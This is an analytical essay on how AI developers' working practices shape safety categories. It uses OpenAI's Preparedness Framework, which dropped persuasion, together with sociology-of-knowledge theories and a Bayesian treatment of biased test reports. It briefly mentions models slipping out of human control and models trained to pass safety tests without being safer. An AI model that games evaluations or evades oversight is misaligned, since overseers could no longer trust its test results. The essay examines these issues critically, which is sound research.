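# How the organisations that produce AI safety concepts shape them

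## What the question asks and the terms it uses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk that the company said it would track in its models. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published sixteen months later, dropped persuasion from the list. OpenAI explained that the risks of persuasion did not fit its criteria for inclusion and that it would deal with them through other policies.

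AI safety is usually described as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. People who do that work need named categories of harm, with boundaries between them and tests for whether a given system belongs in one. The companies that build AI systems have written many of these categories. They also sell the systems, employ many of the people who test them and decide when to release them. OpenAI, for example, took persuasion off its list of risk categories. It may have done so because persuasion is a different sort of danger from a pathogen or a cyberattack, because persuasion did not fit well with the way a company tests and releases models, or for both reasons. The question here is how much of an AI safety category comes from the working practices of the organisation that produced it, and how much from the systems and hazards it describes.

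### Basic terms

A *developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks in different settings. The term includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but not a bank that pays to use one of their models to answer customers' letters.

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a model that could enable severe harm, such as the ability to guide a person with little training through making a biological weapon. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model can have a dangerous capability without posing the same risk. For example, it may be able to explain how to culture a pathogen but decline requests to do so, or its developer may give access only to laboratories it has vetted. OpenAI holds that a developer can generally reduce the risk without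 reducing the capability.

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on such capabilities. It names the dangerous ones, sets thresholds for them and states what the developer will do when a model reaches one. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time.) OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, lists comparable documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Developers keep revising these frameworks. In August 2026, OpenAI was looking to change its own again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's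 *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The OpenAI thresholds described below are those of April 2025 unless another date is given.

A *threshold* is the level of a capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two for each capability it tracks, called High and Critical. At High, safeguards must be in place before release. At Critical, they must be in place during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first designated a model as Critical in *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026. OpenAI wrote that the model, Astra, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, given the right tools and access, with no person guiding each step.

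A *risk taxonomy* is an ordered list of kinds of risk, with rules for what falls under each. It usually includes more risks than the list in a framework, because its entries need no threshold. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by the source of the harm: malicious use (a criminal has a model write a scam), malfunctions (a model gives unreliable advice, or slips out of human control) and systemic risks (wide adoption upsets the labour market). Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, summarise a 2023 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. It sorts mostly by the kind of damage, so it has different headings, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and environmental harm.

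An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to inform a decision about the model. The cheapest kind is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that results for different models are comparable. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark uses questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for knowledge an attacker would want. In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. For example, a virologist might spend a week posing as a malicious user and trying different ways to get past a model's refusals.

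An *uplift study* measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task. Experimenters give two groups of novices the same laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and compare the success rates. In an invented example, if 12 of 40 people finish the task with the model and 6 of 40 finish without it, the rates are 30% and 15%, and the uplift is 15 percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated tests are quick but often give only partial insight, whereas expert red teaming and uplift studies take longer but produce evidence that applies better outside the test.

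A *safety case* is an argument, with such results as evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer that wanted to release a model with High biological capability might claim that malicious users cannot get at the capability because the model refuses their requests, even when they try to get round its refusals. The developer would support this claim with red-teaming results and estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains several claims of this form, including that if the model does not refuse, monitoring will stop or catch the misuser before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.

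### Four claims in the words "shaped by"

The claim that developers' practices shape the categories of AI safety may mean any of four things. The *selection claim* is that these practices determine which harms get a category at all. The *definition claim* is that they determine where a category's boundaries and thresholds lie. The *truth claim* goes further and holds that they make statements about the risk false or unjustified. The *feedback claim* is that a category, once in use, changes the laws, tests or models it describes. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another, as the category of biological weapons shows.

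OpenAI's rules for tracking a capability are an example of selection. The company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria: there is a plausible causal path to severe harm; the company can build or adopt a test that closely follows the danger; the harm is severe; it is new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of, say, 2021; and it is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological weapons fit all five well. Experts can divide the making of a weapon into stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and write test questions for each. A harm that builds up over a decade, with no single event to point to, would be less likely to meet the criteria. Some of the criteria, such as severity, describe the hazard, but measurability depends partly on which tests the company's staff and advisers know how to make. The selection claim can therefore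 be partly true, and a reader can accept it for biological weapons without supposing that anyone invented the danger.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, writing about the boundaries of AI safety as a field, distinguish the concept people think they are applying from the concept that actually determines what they include. A company's published criteria may likewise differ from the considerations that determined its list, and readers cannot tell from the criteria alone whether they do.

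OpenAI's 2023 list defined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single risk category. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had grouped certain risks for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list compact. In 2025 it kept biological and chemical weapons together but moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list of areas for further research, partly because, it said, nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Within the joint category, OpenAI prioritises biological tests and also uses them as indicators of chemical risk.

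OpenAI's choices also shaped the threshold. A model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. The baseline year determines how much a model has to add. If OpenAI had chosen 2025, when novices already had capable chatbots, the same model would have seemed to add less.

A reader can consistently accept the selection and definition claims about biological weapons and reject the truth claim. A pathogen infects people no matter who wrote the category. Whether a particular model helps a novice to grow it depends on the model, the novice and the laboratory, and an uplift study can, in principle, measure that help. Moving the baseline from 2021 to 2025 might put a model below a threshold it was previously above, but the model would give as much help as before. The two verdicts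 would not contradict each other, because they compare the model with different baselines.

To establish the truth claim, someone would have to find a fault in how the test led to the verdict. For example, the benchmark might reward textbook knowledge when the obstacle for a real attacker is laboratory skill, or the testers might have stopped once they had the answer their employer wanted. Such faults may well exist, but finding them requires studying the tests, and knowing who wrote the category is at most a reason to look. A weaker complaint can be made without such a study. Even if every entry on a list is accurate, the selection can mislead a reader who takes the list for a full survey of what might go wrong.

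The same category illustrates feedback. Developers write tests for biological capability and train their models to refuse questions that fall under it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The next evaluation measures a model that the category has helped to make. Thresholds are meant to prompt safeguards, so this is hardly a criticism, but it does make the record harder to interpret. If few people misuse models in this way over the coming years, the danger may have been small, or the safeguards may have worked.

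### Who produces the categories

Developers are the most visible producers of AI safety concepts, individually through their frameworks and jointly through the Frontier Model Forum. Independent evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR and the British organisation Apollo Research, test models that other organisations have trained, and they often have to define a capability before they can design a test for it. Governments have set up institutes for similar work, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Academics publish taxonomies and benchmarks. Funders, such as the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), name the topics they will pay for. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write definitions that companies and auditors can apply consistently.

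Few categories have a single author. OpenAI drew its five criteria partly from Meta's framework. Where it sees fit, it also incorporates legal mandates and feedback from academics, outside experts, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government. The International AI Safety Report also involved several kinds of organisation. Its writers come mostly from universities and research organisations, and the UK AI Security Institute helped to provide the secretariat. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

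Companies are not the only organisations that select which risks to cover. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. Their stated reasons were that frontier risks are highly uncertain and that other assessments, including a United Nations scientific panel, cover the broader concerns. Anyone who attributes an omission from a developer's list to the developer's commercial position should therefore check whether organisations with nothing to sell have omitted the same risk.

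### Why the answer matters in practice

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, who they work with, and who politicians consult as experts. They say people often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it, although it also aims to prevent harm from AI systems. They propose counting all work with that aim as AI safety and judging each effort on its merits.

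The categories have also begun to enter the law, which gives their boundaries a force they did not have as company policy. OpenAI has published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and "harmful manipulation", which includes at least part of what the company once tracked as persuasion. It also states that OpenAI's two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so one developer can use two sets of boundaries at once, depending on the purpose.

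A legislator's response should depend on which of the four claims holds. If the selection claim holds, there is reason to add categories that developers have left out. If the definition claim holds, the legislator should ask who set a threshold, and against what baseline, before writing it into a statute. Only the truth claim would justify setting aside a developer's finding that a model has, or has not, crossed a threshold. The feedback claim matters for timing, because a category becomes harder to change once companies have built their tests and compliance departments around it.

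Auditors face the same problem on a smaller scale. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI will have outside organisations test a model's tracked capabilities if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. An auditor working within those terms can confirm that the company respected every threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement without learning anything about persuasion, which is not a tracked capability.

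## Theoretical arguments from the sociology of knowledge

The idea that a group's way of living and working affects what it counts as knowledge is about a century old. Most of those who developed it wrote about political parties, hospitals, dams and schools. Their arguments can help explain why people create a category for a harm or where they draw the category's boundary. Hardly any of these arguments could show, without further evidence, that a statement about AI risk is false.

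### The social position of the knower

Karl Mannheim (1893–1947), a Hungarian-born sociologist, argued in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) that what a person can notice and say about society depends partly on that person's position in it. In his view, people think as members of groups, with concepts that their groups supply. Groups occupy different positions in society, so they have different experiences and come to use different concepts.

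The *Précis of Mannheim's Ideology and Utopia* explains that Mannheim distinguished two kinds of suspicion. In the narrower kind, a critic thinks the speaker's interests have distorted a particular assertion, but still shares enough standards with the speaker to settle the matter. In the broader kind, the critic doubts the speaker's total outlook, including the categories the speaker uses. A critic who says that a company played down a test result to protect a launch has the narrower suspicion, and a second look at the result could resolve it. Repeating the test would not answer a critic with the broader suspicion, who might say that people who build models for a living see danger as a property of a model, something to test for and patch, and so overlook the market power of the company that owns it.

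Mannheim insisted that analysts apply the same treatment to their own views. This invites the objection that if every view has a social root, no view can claim to be true. He answered with a position he called relationism. As Max Horkheimer's critical essay *A New Concept of Ideology* (1930) summarises it, all thought is rooted in a definite social situation, but this is supposed not to entail relativism. A partial view can still be knowledge, just as a photograph of a house taken from the street accurately shows the front. The comparison makes Mannheim's position look stronger than it is, because photographers agree on how to combine pictures of a house, and he had no equally clear method for combining political outlooks.

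Mannheim also limited the scope of his argument. *Karl Mannheim's Sociology of Political Knowledge*, published by E-International Relations, quotes a passage in which he contrasts political knowledge, which he thought inseparable from interest and motivation, with the "exact" sciences. AI safety categories involve both kinds of knowledge. Whether a model can write a working exploit for a given piece of software is close to an exact question, but deciding whether harm becomes "severe" at hundreds or thousands of deaths requires judgement, which people's positions may well influence. Mannheim's argument therefore gives some support to the selection and definition claims, but much less to the truth claim.

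David Bloor, a British sociologist of science, dropped the exemption for the exact sciences in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) and called his approach the strong programme. The course notes *David Bloor & the strong programme* list its four tenets. Sociology should be causal, looking for the causes of beliefs; impartial, examining true and false beliefs alike; symmetrical, explaining both by the same kinds of cause; and reflexive, applying all this to itself. Symmetry is the controversial tenet. The argument for it is that every belief has causes, and that the truth of a belief does not explain why anyone holds it, since people fail to believe many truths. Explaining the beliefs we share by evidence and the ones we reject by social pressure therefore assumes what it needs to show.

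Bloor expressly allowed that other types of causes work alongside social ones, though readers often take him to mean that only social causes count. Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, objected in *The Pseudo-Science of Science?* (1981) that beliefs reached by reasoning may have a different kind of cause from beliefs reached without it. This is a good objection to a rule that excludes evidence from explanations of belief, but it is weaker if sociologists may cite evidence as a cause of anybody's belief.

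In debates about AI, the symmetry rule is useful mainly as a check on how people explain beliefs. Suppose a critic attributes a company's finding that one model is safe to commercial pressure, and its later finding that another is dangerous to a wish to advertise a powerful product. Commercial motive then explains both findings, so it gives no reason to expect one over the other. A defender who attributes the company's findings to evidence and the critic's doubts to ideology breaks the rule in the company's favour. Both should say what evidence, incentives and training contributed to each belief, including their own.

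### Classification and measurement

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification systems including the International Classification of Diseases, race classification under apartheid, and a classification of nursing work developed at the University of Iowa. They argued that any classification has to simplify, that the people who design it make some things easy to record and others hard, and that people stop noticing these choices once records, budgets and software depend on them. A classification therefore has moral and practical effects even when every entry is accurate.

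The Iowa case shows the trade-off. Nurses did a great deal of work that hospital records ignored, such as keeping up a patient's spirits. Once this work had a name and a code, administrators could credit it and pay for it, but they could also time it, compare it between wards and cut it. Being left out of a classification can therefore be a loss or a protection. The loss would be similar in AI, where a harm with no entry in a frontier safety framework has no threshold and probably no team whose job is to test for it.

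In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argued that officials often replace judgement with strict rules of calculation because outsiders distrust them. A secure elite can rely on its own discretion, but a body that has to defend itself to outsiders needs a procedure that appears to leave no room for favouritism. His main example was the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose cost-benefit rules became more uniform as railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its dam projects. French state engineers, whose standing was more secure, also calculated but were freer to depart from the result.

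If Porter is right, a developer under hostile scrutiny can be expected to move towards numerical thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons still depends on the word "meaningful", and the company decides what is meaningful. That may be because nobody yet knows how to set a defensible number. It may also be because outsiders have so far had little power to demand one. One way to test Porter's theory is to see how the wording changes, if at all, once regulators or courts can challenge it.

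Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens's *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998) and *A Sociology of Quantification* (2008) examine how converting different qualities into amounts on a common scale affects what is measured. Such a scale makes things comparable by discarding whatever it does not capture. People who know they will be judged by it change their behaviour. Espeland and Michael Sauder found this in American law schools, which altered their admissions and spending in response to a magazine's rankings. A score can therefore rise while the quality it stands for stays the same. This is a reason to inspect any benchmark that influences a release decision, though it does not show in advance that a particular benchmark has failed.

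### Categories that change what they describe

Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "co-production" to describe how knowledge and institutions shape each other. In *States of Knowledge* (2004), she argued that societies need institutions to produce and certify knowledge, and that institutions need knowledge to define their tasks and justify their authority. Neither comes first, so an account that treats one as the fixed cause of the other is incomplete. For example, a government that believes frontier models pose a distinct danger may set up an institute to test them. The institute's findings about frontier models then make it seem more natural to treat them as a separate policy category.

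Jasanoff called co-production an idiom, a way of interpreting complicated events, rather than a theory with laws that yield predictions. The term describes cases where a category and an institution develop together, but it would probably also describe cases where the institution rejects the category. Testing whether a developer's practice shaped a category therefore requires a narrower claim that specifies a mechanism and a date.

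In *Making Up People* (1986) and *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking argued that when experts classify people, those people may learn of the classification and act differently, as may the institutions that treat them. The people then no longer fit the experts' original description, so the experts revise it. Hacking called this looping. He contrasted people with microbes, which respond to what doctors do to them but are not aware of how doctors classify them.

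A language model is hard to place in this contrast. Like the microbe, it can be changed by a category without understanding it, because its developer can train it to refuse requests that fall under a heading in the framework. But it also learns from text, including text about how AI systems behave and how people test them, so descriptions of AI systems can affect it that way too. Hacking's theory does not establish how large either effect is, but it implies that to demonstrate one, an observer would have to find a change in the model that would have been absent or smaller without the category.

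OpenAI also differs from most of the cases that sociologists of science have studied because it makes the models it classifies. It writes the category, trains the model, runs the test and decides what follows from the result, whereas a physicist can define a type of particle but does not manufacture it to suit the definition. When a newly trained model falls below a threshold, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has reduced the danger or only taught the model to pass the test.

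### Policy, practice and imitation

John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) explains how a company might publish a safety policy for reasons other than safety. It starts from the premise that organisations need legitimacy as well as efficiency. They gain legitimacy by adopting structures that their society considers proper, such as a planning department or a complaints procedure. These structures often fit badly with the daily work. Organisations therefore tend to keep the structures but let the work go on separately, which is the original sense of "decoupling", and they avoid inspections that would expose the gap.

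Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), later pointed out a second way a policy can fail: an organisation may carry it out faithfully without achieving its aim. A developer that writes a framework and ignores it at release time has separated policy from practice. Practice is separated from results when the developer runs every test it promised, but the tests have little to do with how attackers behave. This second failure is harder to see from outside because the developer has done what it said it would. Not every framework is ceremonial, however, and the extra biological safeguards that several companies added in 2025 are at least some evidence that policy had affected practice.

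In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed three reasons why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other even when this does not make them more efficient. Governments and powerful partners may demand a certain structure. Organisations that are unsure what to do may copy others that seem successful. Staff who trained in the same places and belong to the same networks may also bring the same ideas of good practice to each employer.

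Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, cite DiMaggio and Powell's work to explain why philanthropists, government agencies and investors all turned towards AI in 2023: many feared being left behind. The work is at least as relevant to the companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI borrowed some of its criteria from Meta, so similar lists at the two companies would not be two independent discoveries of the same danger. The companies may also have copied a good idea because it was good. DiMaggio and Powell's argument is a reason not to treat agreement as evidence that an idea is right, but it does not show that the idea is wrong.

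### What the vagueness of "safety" does

Two applications of these theories to AI start by observing that people use the word "safety" for different things. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. In the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), safety meant preventing harm, including discrimination, in ordinary use. California's bill SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A hiring system that rejects qualified women would violate the Blueprint but fall outside the scope of SB 1047.

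Wang argues that safety is nevertheless useful as a *boundary object*. Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, where scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and administrators worked with the same specimens for different purposes. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing, so the groups can cooperate without first agreeing on its purpose. Wang's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which put civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign developers under one heading.

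The argument that "safety" is a boundary object needs a premise that is usually left out, which is that the groups sharing the object have a working arrangement in which each tailors it to its own needs and passes it on. Star had meant the concept to include this, and in *This Is Not a Boundary Object* (2010) she complained that readers had reduced the concept to the idea that a thing means different things to different people. Museum specimens fit her fuller description, and an evaluation report that a company writes, a government institute checks and an insurer uses would fit it rather well. The word "safety" on its own may not. Wang also criticises some vague terms, such as "catastrophic risk", which in his view mostly serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down a fuller debate about safety.

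Vertesi and colleagues use the phrase "the Project of AI" for the effort by companies and financiers to build a network of power out of chips, data centres, investments and political ties. They argue that public discussion mostly goes to "decoys": what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, which jobs it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it. Their argument can be put in three premises. First, the companies' power depends more on the network than on any model's abilities. Second, attention to technical details leaves the network unexamined. Third, even hostile work on those details supplies things the network needs, such as legitimacy and a market for "safer" products. They conclude that debate about safety tends to strengthen the companies, regardless of who starts it or why.

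Vertesi and colleagues argue that companies use the word "safety" to signal different things to different audiences. Anthropic's founders, for instance, left OpenAI over existential risk, and the company has since described a "portfolio approach" that also covers the concerns of people who work on responsible AI. Wang thinks this flexibility makes cooperation possible, while Vertesi and colleagues see it as a means of misdirection. If "safety" works as a boundary object, as Wang suggests, groups with different aims should use what the others produce, and company decisions should sometimes change as a result. If it works as a decoy, meetings and papers should multiply without changing decisions about investment and release.

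The paper is a conceptual essay and does not carry out such a test. Its weakest point is how broadly it uses the term "decoy". A decoy may be deliberate or accidental, and may come from companies, journalists or the companies' fiercest critics. Even work on biased algorithms and on suicides linked to chatbots, harms the paper calls reprehensible, can end up serving the Project of AI, so it is hard to think of a technical debate that would not count. The paper's proposals are more definite than its diagnosis. They include stronger antitrust enforcement and higher capital gains taxes, which one can support without believing that safety research is a distraction.

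### What a belief's origin can show

All of these arguments can lead to the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of inferring that a belief is true or false from its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but later experiments showed that benzene does have this structure. Likewise, a risk may be real even if a company adopted the risk category to please investors.

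An argument commits the genetic fallacy only if it uses a claim's origins to infer whether the claim is true. The question of why persuasion disappeared from OpenAI's list is about origins, so an answer that cites origins does not commit the fallacy. The selection and definition claims are also about origins.

Even for the truth claim, origin can count as evidence when the reader has to rely on the producer's word. Probability theory gives the rule. Suppose a developer reports that its model is below a threshold. The odds that this is so, after the report, are

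odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the model is below) ÷ P(report if the model is above).

Bias weakens the support that a report provides, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model is equally likely to be above or below a threshold. An independent tester reports "below" for 90% of the models that are below and 10% of those that are above. The ratio of these rates is 9, so a report of "below" raises the probability that the model is below from 50% to 90%. A tester under commercial pressure reports "below" for 95% of the models that are below and 60% of those that are above. The ratio is then about 1.6, and the same report raises the probability only to 61%. If the tester would have reported "below" regardless of the result, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, because the report provides no information. The tester's motive does not make the model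 more likely to be above the threshold in any of these cases.

A report against the company's interest remains strong evidence. The tester under pressure reports "above" for 5% of the models that are below the threshold and 40% of those that are above it, so this report is eight times as likely for a model that is above. The reader should then be 89% confident that the model is above the threshold, almost as confident as after the same report from the independent tester. This assumes that a finding of danger hurts the company, but many critics think such findings also help to sell the product. If the company would report "above" for 30% of harmless models in order to impress customers, the same report raises the probability of danger only to 57%. Arguments about motives are therefore arguments about these rates, which researchers can investigate by comparing a company's reports with those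 of outsiders who tested the same models.

The motives of whoever ran a test matter much less once outsiders can repeat it or read its full record. Who made a claim matters most when the data are secret, the test is new and the people who could check the claim work for the organisation that made it.

Sociologists face a related difficulty, which Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch described in *Ontological Gerrymandering* (1985), an essay about research on social problems. In one of their examples, sociologists had noticed that American officials described marijuana as addictive at one time and not at another. The sociologists reasoned that the drug had stayed the same, so the change must have had a social cause. Woolgar and Pawluch pointed out that this reasoning treats the officials' statements as products of their circumstances but the sociologists' own statement about the drug as plain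 fact. According to Puddephatt's summary of the charge in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker* (2021), the consistent course is to treat every party's claims as claims, without deciding which are correct.

Hardly anyone who wants to influence policy can follow that advice fully. Vertesi and colleagues cite the essay to criticise participants in the debate who keep changing how they frame AI. Yet their own paper treats AI's inevitability and much talk of its safety as decoys, and the network of power behind them as real, which is the selective treatment that Woolgar and Pawluch objected to. This treatment can still be defensible, because investments, ownership and supply contracts leave records that do not depend on any theory of AI. But that defence relies on evidence, and a developer is equally entitled to use evidence to defend its claims about biological capability.

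The marijuana inference fails more often for AI than for drugs because AI systems change so fast. OpenAI's models changed between December 2023 and April 2025, so we can't assume that the danger from persuasive models stayed the same and conclude that OpenAI had reasons of its own for dropping the category. To support that conclusion, a researcher would have to measure the models' persuasiveness at both dates or show that OpenAI's stated reasons don't account for the decision.

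Hacking's *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) suggests avoiding many of these disputes by asking exactly what is said to be constructed. People who call something a social construction usually mean that it need not have existed, or need not be as it is, but they may be referring to an idea or to the things the idea describes. Hacking's example was the "woman refugee". Lawyers and officials created the classification, and it affects how a woman who has fled is treated, but they did not create her or the war she fled. "AI risk is socially constructed" is ambiguous in the same way. The claim is plausible if it refers to OpenAI's category of biological weapons, but false if it refers to the pathogen.

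### The distraction argument

The best-known argument of this kind about AI is that talk of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction, serves companies by drawing attention away from harm that AI already does. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found versions of this argument in a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, then reconstructed it as a formal argument.

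The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they advocate self-regulation, allows companies to frame public debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from present harms. Together they imply that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

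Funding for generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for 2022. The paper argues that the success of ChatGPT explains this increase better than concern about extinction does, and that it also explains the concern. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they have been prominent in those of many other industries, and tobacco and energy companies gained their influence while playing risks down. On legislation, the paper cites California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk. Against the second premise, it argues that attention is not a fixed quantity, citing a 2023 analysis in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction increased. It concludes that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but concedes that some distraction is possible.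 For example, removing bias from training data may do little to reduce the risk of extinction, and a budget has to favour one or the other.

One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Dismissing the reply for that reason would be a genetic fallacy, particularly since its evidence is public. However, most of that evidence consists of single examples, and some is out of date. President Trump revoked one of the main examples, Biden's executive order, in January 2025. Trends also don't settle the causal question, because interest in AI ethics might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, and neither side has a good estimate of what would have happened.

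More importantly, the reply concerns the attention of the public and legislators, not the categories themselves. Newspapers and parliaments can attend to both kinds of harm while a company's framework covers only one, so evidence that the public was not distracted would not refute the selection claim about frameworks. Even if companies benefit from talk of extinction, that benefit may not be why anyone started talking about it. To show that it was, a critic would need to identify a mechanism, such as funding that followed the topic or executives who chose it over others.

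Vertesi and colleagues also warn of distraction, but they count attention to algorithmic bias among the things that can draw critics away from the companies' power. Moving researchers from future harms to present ones would therefore not satisfy them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond differently, by proposing a broader definition that counts all work that aims to prevent harm from AI as AI safety. They defend it against two narrower conceptions, one that limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They ask which concept best explains what existing research has in common and which is most likely to reduce harm. On the first question, they observe that a model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text. They also observe that many safety techniques don't depend on the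 kind of harm. Limiting the field to catastrophic harm would split this work. Treating it as safety engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent system would have reason to seek power, though almost everyone counts that work as AI safety.

The paper's argument that its definition would reduce harm is less convincing. It describes three hypothetical research communities, one for each conception. In the one that adopts the paper's definition, people rank projects by how much harm each should prevent. This community prevents the most harm because the paper describes it that way. Real researchers might not rank projects like this under a broader label. To do so, they would have to compare a small chance of a pandemic with the certainty of many unfair loan decisions, which would require the sort of common scale whose side effects Espeland and Stevens described. The paper's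 reply to people who fear that catastrophic risk would lose out is that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would keep its place if work on it proved to have more merit.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that under the catastrophic conception developers could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. A wider definition would make this harder, because a company could no longer claim to have dealt with safety by addressing four or five capabilities. It would still leave out some of what critics care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count private concentration of power among the harms, but they place questions about whether power is legitimate largely outside the field, since these are not naturally questions about harm. Those questions are a good part of what Vertesi and colleagues want people to study.

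### Four explanations and what each predicts

The theories allow four main explanations for any given category. It may reflect the producer's own products, tests, staff and departments. It may reflect a real danger that competent people found. It may have come from earlier books, other professions or funders. Or the law may have required it. For instance, "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" was a standard phrase in military and civil defence long before anyone trained a language model, so its presence in a company's framework need not reflect anything about AI companies.

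More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and one may explain why a category exists while another explains where its threshold is set. But they lead to different expectations about when a category will change and who will share it.

| Explanation | When the category should appear or change | Who should share it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer's practice | After a new test, a new product or a reorganisation | Producers with similar products and methods | The company keeps a category that it cannot easily test and that delays its releases |
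| The hazard itself | After an incident, or after evidence that models can do more | Anyone who studies the same systems, including bodies with nothing to sell | A serious, well-documented harm stays off the list for years |
| Ideas from outside | After others publish the idea, and before the company has evidence from its own models | Organisations with common staff, funders or reading | The category has no earlier source, or close contacts never adopt it |
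| Legal pressure | Around the drafting or start of a law | Companies under the same law, with different lists for different jurisdictions | The same wording was in use before the law, or is common where the law does not apply |

Agreement between companies' lists is the weakest evidence because each explanation can account for it. Rivals may share working methods, face the same danger, read the same books or answer to the same regulator. Disagreement is more useful. If two companies with similar models and the same legal duties keep different lists, the hazard and the law are unlikely to explain the difference, and working methods or outside ideas become more likely explanations. The comparison should not assume that each company has a single interest, since a company is a coalition of groups with different aims, as Richard Cyert and James March argued in the 1960s and Graham Allison argued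 after them.

Timing can help distinguish between explanations when agreement alone cannot, provided one checks the direction of influence. Legislators often borrow from company documents, so if a statute and a company framework use the same phrase, the dates of their drafts show which could have copied the other. Ideas from outside the companies need a similar check, because writers who described a danger before the companies did may have been right about it. If an early book and a later experiment both support a category, it is useful to ask whether the company would have kept the category had the experiment produced the opposite result.

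OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is one case to which these expectations apply. If the company's practice explains why persuasion left the list in 2025, its records should show trouble with testing persuasion or assigning it to a team. If the hazard explains it, there should be results suggesting that models were less dangerously persuasive than people had feared, or that the harm was of another kind. The appearance of "harmful manipulation" in the framework that OpenAI wrote to match Californian and European rules fits legal pressure better than either explanation. But legal pressure does not explain the earlier removal, so the two changes may well have had different causes.

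The best test of these explanations would be an incident that fits none of the existing categories. If hazards shape companies' lists of risks, several companies should soon add a new entry, including those the incident did not embarrass. If practice shapes the lists, staff will tend to record the incident under an existing heading, perhaps sincerely. Diane Vaughan found that engineers had done this with warning signs before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. If legal pressure matters most, companies should leave their lists unchanged until a regulator asks for a change.

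## How companies' lists of dangerous capabilities changed between versions

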